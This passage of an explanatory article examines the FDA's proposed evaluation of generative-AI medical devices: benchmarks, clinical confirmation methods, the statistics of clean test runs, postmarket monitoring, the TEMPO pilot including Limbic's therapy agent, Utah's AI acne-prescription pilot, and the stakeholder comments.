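
The robustness element comes closest to replacing a requirement for fixed outputs. A tester would send the same message many times, along with reworded versions, and check whether the answers agree on the important points.

The first two elements also penalise excessive caution. The FDA would count needless hospital visits as harm, and a device that refuses reasonable questions fails under the second element. Developers therefore couldn't pass by restricting an LLM so heavily that it hardly answers anything.

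Developers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. Graders would have to be independent of both the device's developer and the model's supplier. The FDA contemplates that a grader might be an LLM, subject to the same rule. Innolitics thinks this could save experts a lot of time. For example, clinicians might grade 1,000 reports, and a developer could use their grades to build an LLM judge for the rest. But an LLM judge can be consistently wrong, as Lyu and colleagues found, so clinicians would need to keep checking a sample of its grades.

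Shared benchmarks would let reviewers compare products directly. The FDA recognises that public test questions may have been in a model's training data, that leading models may all score near the maximum, and that the questions may not represent real patients. WSGR reports that the agency is asking whether outside organisations could hold secret test sets to reduce the chance that models have been trained on the questions.

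According to Lenz, a more basic omission is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Pass marks should come from those requirements. Lenz also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can miss problems that appear when real people use the device. The FDA lists five ways to look for them, roughly in order of rigour and exposure of patients:

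1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The developer runs the device on information that real patients have already provided.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs during real care, but nobody giving or receiving care sees its output.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors talk to the device as if they were ill.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
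5. **A prospective study.** Researchers recruit people and follow what happens when they use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The agency says it might not always require a prospective study. But Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, argues that the first two methods don't work for interactive devices, because each reply affects what the user says next. If the old version of a chatbot asked about temperature and the new one asks about breathing, the recorded conversation has no answer to the new question.

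That objection is right for a symptom chatbot but weaker for the second version of the fever app. There, the LLM mainly extracts an age and a weight, so a developer could run it on thousands of old messages and count the errors. Giving the LLM a narrow role lets developers use evidence that is easier to collect, so they have a reason to limit its role even without a rule favouring fixed code.

Open-ended advice often has no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with what would happen without the device, such as delayed care or no care. That might be the fairest comparison for a consumer app, since a parent at 3 a.m. might otherwise use a search engine or a general chatbot. But it could also excuse a mediocre product because the alternatives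 are worse.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent test conversations and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* when *p* is small.

3,000 tests with no serious failures support a failure rate below about 0.1%. Across a million real conversations, that still allows up to about 1,000 serious failures. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't establish that.

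| Clean tests | Failure rate they support | Failures still possible per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | Below 0.001% | 10 |

A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%. To support 0.1% with one failure, the developer would have had to plan for about 4,700 tests. Adding tests until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation, so it is better to fix the number of tests in advance.

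Whether a 0.1% failure rate is acceptable depends on what counts as a failure and who might catch it. That rate could be good enough for misread weights if the parent checks each one, but it would be alarming for fatal insulin doses. The FDA hasn't proposed thresholds.

If the developer tests the finished device, 3,000 clean conversations support the same bound for a wrapped LLM as for a free-form one. The wrapper helps by making clean results more likely. Where fixed code takes over a task completely, the developer may not need to rely on a sample.

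### How the inference can fail

The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose 2% of parents mix pounds and kilograms in the same message, and the LLM misreads the weight in a tenth of those messages. That alone would cause 2,000 errors per million conversations. If the developer's staff wrote the test messages and never mixed units, all 3,000 tests could show no errors. A representative sample would include about 60 mixed messages, and the LLM would have only a 0.2% chance of reading them all correctly.

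Even a representative sample provides little information about small groups. If those 60 messages produced no failures, the failure rate for parents who mix units could plausibly still be as high as 5%. The developer would need to test rare but dangerous situations separately, with many more cases than a representative sample would contain.

The tests also have to be independent. A developer could produce 3,000 conversations by rewording 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the LLM tends to handle every version of a scenario either well or badly, the developer has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the upper bound is closer to 10%. This mistake is easy to make with simulated patients, because one LLM can generate thousands of conversations that differ only superficially.

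Graders miss things too. If they recognise only 80% of serious failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a rate of about 0.125%.

After a model update, the inference no longer holds, because the tests were run on the old model. The new model may well be better, but the developer can't carry over the old bound without assuming that the two behave alike. Reusing the old test set is also less informative if the developer has been adjusting the prompt to pass it.

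### Less certainty before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept greater uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring. Developers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Developers could also watch for gradual changes in the device's users, data or performance. The FDA asks whether software agents could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those agents.

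Innolitics enthusiastically supports the trade. The consultancy argues that a premarket study examines one version of a model and one group of people, and can bankrupt the company, which often hasn't earned anything yet. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics advises device companies and has lobbied for this change since 2024, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it is right that a premarket study can't cover later versions of the model.

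Relying on review after release moves some of the risk from companies to users. Suppose a device fails seriously in one conversation in 10,000, and clinicians review a random 1% of conversations. In a million conversations there would be 100 failures, and the clinicians would see one on average. Reviewers can find more by concentrating on complaints or risky topics, but only after users have been exposed to the failures.

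Innolitics also suggested rerunning a test every night to detect unannounced changes by a supplier. This would quickly reveal a model that had become much worse, but it would often miss small changes. If the failure rate rose from 0.05% to 0.1%, the expected number of failures in 3,000 tests would rise from 1.5 to 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lenz notes that FDA guidance on De Novo requests and premarket approval already allows data collected after a device goes on sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data in practice. She thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, while the ideas for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes.

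### Voluntary files on foundation models

The FDA also suggests extending its system of confidential device master files to foundation models. According to Innolitics, a *Foundation Model Device Master File* might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its guardrails and its results for different groups of people. It might also include a commitment to announce updates. If the supplier gave permission, app developers could refer to the file in their own submissions. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each developer would still have to show that the finished device works.

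Suppliers would take part voluntarily, and the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". The information would also be confidential, so the app's developer couldn't see it or use it to design better tests. The commitment to announce updates could help the developer directly if the supplier also told its customers. Covington reports that the FDA is also asking about contracts and technical controls that would let developers detect and respond to such updates.

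### TEMPO and Limbic's telephone therapist

The FDA is already testing staged evidence in a pilot called TEMPO. Giese, a partner at Innolitics, describes it as a narrow route to market in which companies collect some of their evidence after launch and later use it to support a 510(k) or De Novo submission. During the pilot, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion rather than authorising the products, so TEMPO is consistent with the government's statement in September that no generative AI device had received authorisation.

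One participant, Limbic, makes Unpacked, which provides therapy by telephone to Medicare patients with depression. An AI voice agent conducts scheduled 20-minute sessions based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and patients can also call at any hour to check in. Clinicians employed by the company review sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over. The product isn't for people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, or for frail patients over 80.

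Unpacked surrounds its LLM with software that Limbic calls a cognitive layer. This software screens each message for risk, works out the patient's state of mind, writes a tightly constrained prompt and checks the LLM's draft before the patient hears it. It is only partly a deterministic wrapper, because it includes a hand-tuned decision tree but uses other trained models for many of its checks.

Limbic tested the layer in a randomised study with 227 volunteers who had problems such as low mood or worry. Each had one session with a human therapist, an LLM alone or the same LLM with the layer. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. The LLMs with the layer scored 4.5 on average on a standard scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the LLMs alone. They also scored higher than the human therapists.

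The comparison with the bare LLM, which few studies include, supports the FDA's decision to focus on the finished device, since the same model performed very differently inside the layer than on its own. The study also tested four foundation models, which varied in quality on their own but were similar inside the layer. This suggests that a developer could replace the model without losing much quality on average.

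It is much weaker evidence about rare harm. The clinicians rated how well each session followed good practice, not whether anyone got better, and each volunteer had only one session. Even if all 227 sessions had been free of serious failures, the true rate of such failures could have been above 1%. None of the volunteers reported being at risk of harming themselves.

The layer's own parts are far from perfect. The one that detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of dangerous messages that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, this detector would miss about three dangerous messages in ten, but one that caught 95% could get the same score by raising many false alarms. The exclusions and the supervising clinicians are therefore important safeguards, and most consumer apps have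 neither.

Limbic also analysed 19,674 real conversations from 8,920 users of its existing products. The researchers compared an LLM's scores with clinicians' ratings, then used the LLM to score the conversations on the same competence scale. This is close to the monitoring that the FDA describes, though the scores measure the quality of therapy and don't show how often replies were dangerous.

Giese infers that the FDA considered Limbic's evidence good enough for the product to go on sale, but acknowledges that the public record doesn't show what the agency reviewed. The other participants have published little about their study designs. They are SonderMind (a behavioural health company), Cadence (whose software adjusts blood pressure drugs) and Dexcom (whose programme combines glucose monitoring with generative AI). Before joining, Dexcom had kept its generative glucose summaries out of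 FDA review by calling them a wellness feature.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a simpler version of the same idea. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The company says the pilot is a first in the US. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

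Physician review decreases as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 3%, falling to 0.6% if there were still none after 500.

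Those guarantees would be poor for insulin, but the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should do little harm. On the FDA's grid, this would be a highly autonomous function with limited consequences. The short list is also a simple deterministic limit, which makes the small samples easier to accept. Utah can decide who may prescribe within the state, but it can't exempt a product from federal device law.

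### What the commenters wanted

The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They gave the agency competing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and foundation model suppliers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that products with slightly different positions on the axes could face very different requirements, and that companies would then design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. The worry is reasonable because companies already choose wellness claims partly to avoid device review.

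The Chamber objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that information to discuss at a future appointment is much less dangerous than advice to change a medicine immediately. That is true, but the Chamber also wants risk to depend on whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. In most consumer apps no qualified person does, so the Chamber's test would often give the same result as the FDA's.

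It also argues against the word "competency", which could suggest that a device has general, human-like ability, and favors tests of specific tasks. The ten elements already consist largely of such tests, so the practical difference may be small. The analogy with doctors still needs care. Medical schools and hospitals have long experience of how exam results relate to a doctor's later work, but much less experience with LLMs, which can do well on difficult questions and still fail on easy ones when the wording changes.

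Clinicians were more concerned about who is responsible when a device fails. Vaidya reports that provider groups argued the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This conflicts with proposals that treat a device as lower-risk because a clinician reviews its output, since the clinician would then have to catch its mistakes. In a framework for agentic AI published that month, the American Medical Association (AMA) took the related position that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce (2026), in *AMA*). The AMA has also called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI.

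Companies may disagree about monitoring. Innolitics wants more monitoring in exchange for lighter review before sale. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, opposed universal monitoring requirements in comments on an earlier FDA request. It told the agency that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could harm both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. If companies got the lighter review but blocked compulsory monitoring, users would bear more risk and get little in return.

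Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients also sent comments. Patients have the most at stake in the argument over monitoring because they would use devices whose failure rates were still uncertain. They would also lose if premarket requirements were so heavy that only general chatbots remained available.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has the authority to regulate devices that can perform a doctor's duties. It also reports a fear of confusion between regulators. In the US, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. If the FDA assesses software much as an examiner assesses a doctor, it comes close to doing the states' job, and Utah's pilot shows a state coming close to doing the FDA's. The doubt about the FDA's authority is less serious for a dose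 calculator than for an AI that diagnoses and prescribes on its own.

This disagreement predates the discussion paper. In January 2025, after the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI, AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

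The FDA had published no formal response by early December 2026. In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would "inform the development of future guidance", but gave no date. At an industry conference in Boston in October, US and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
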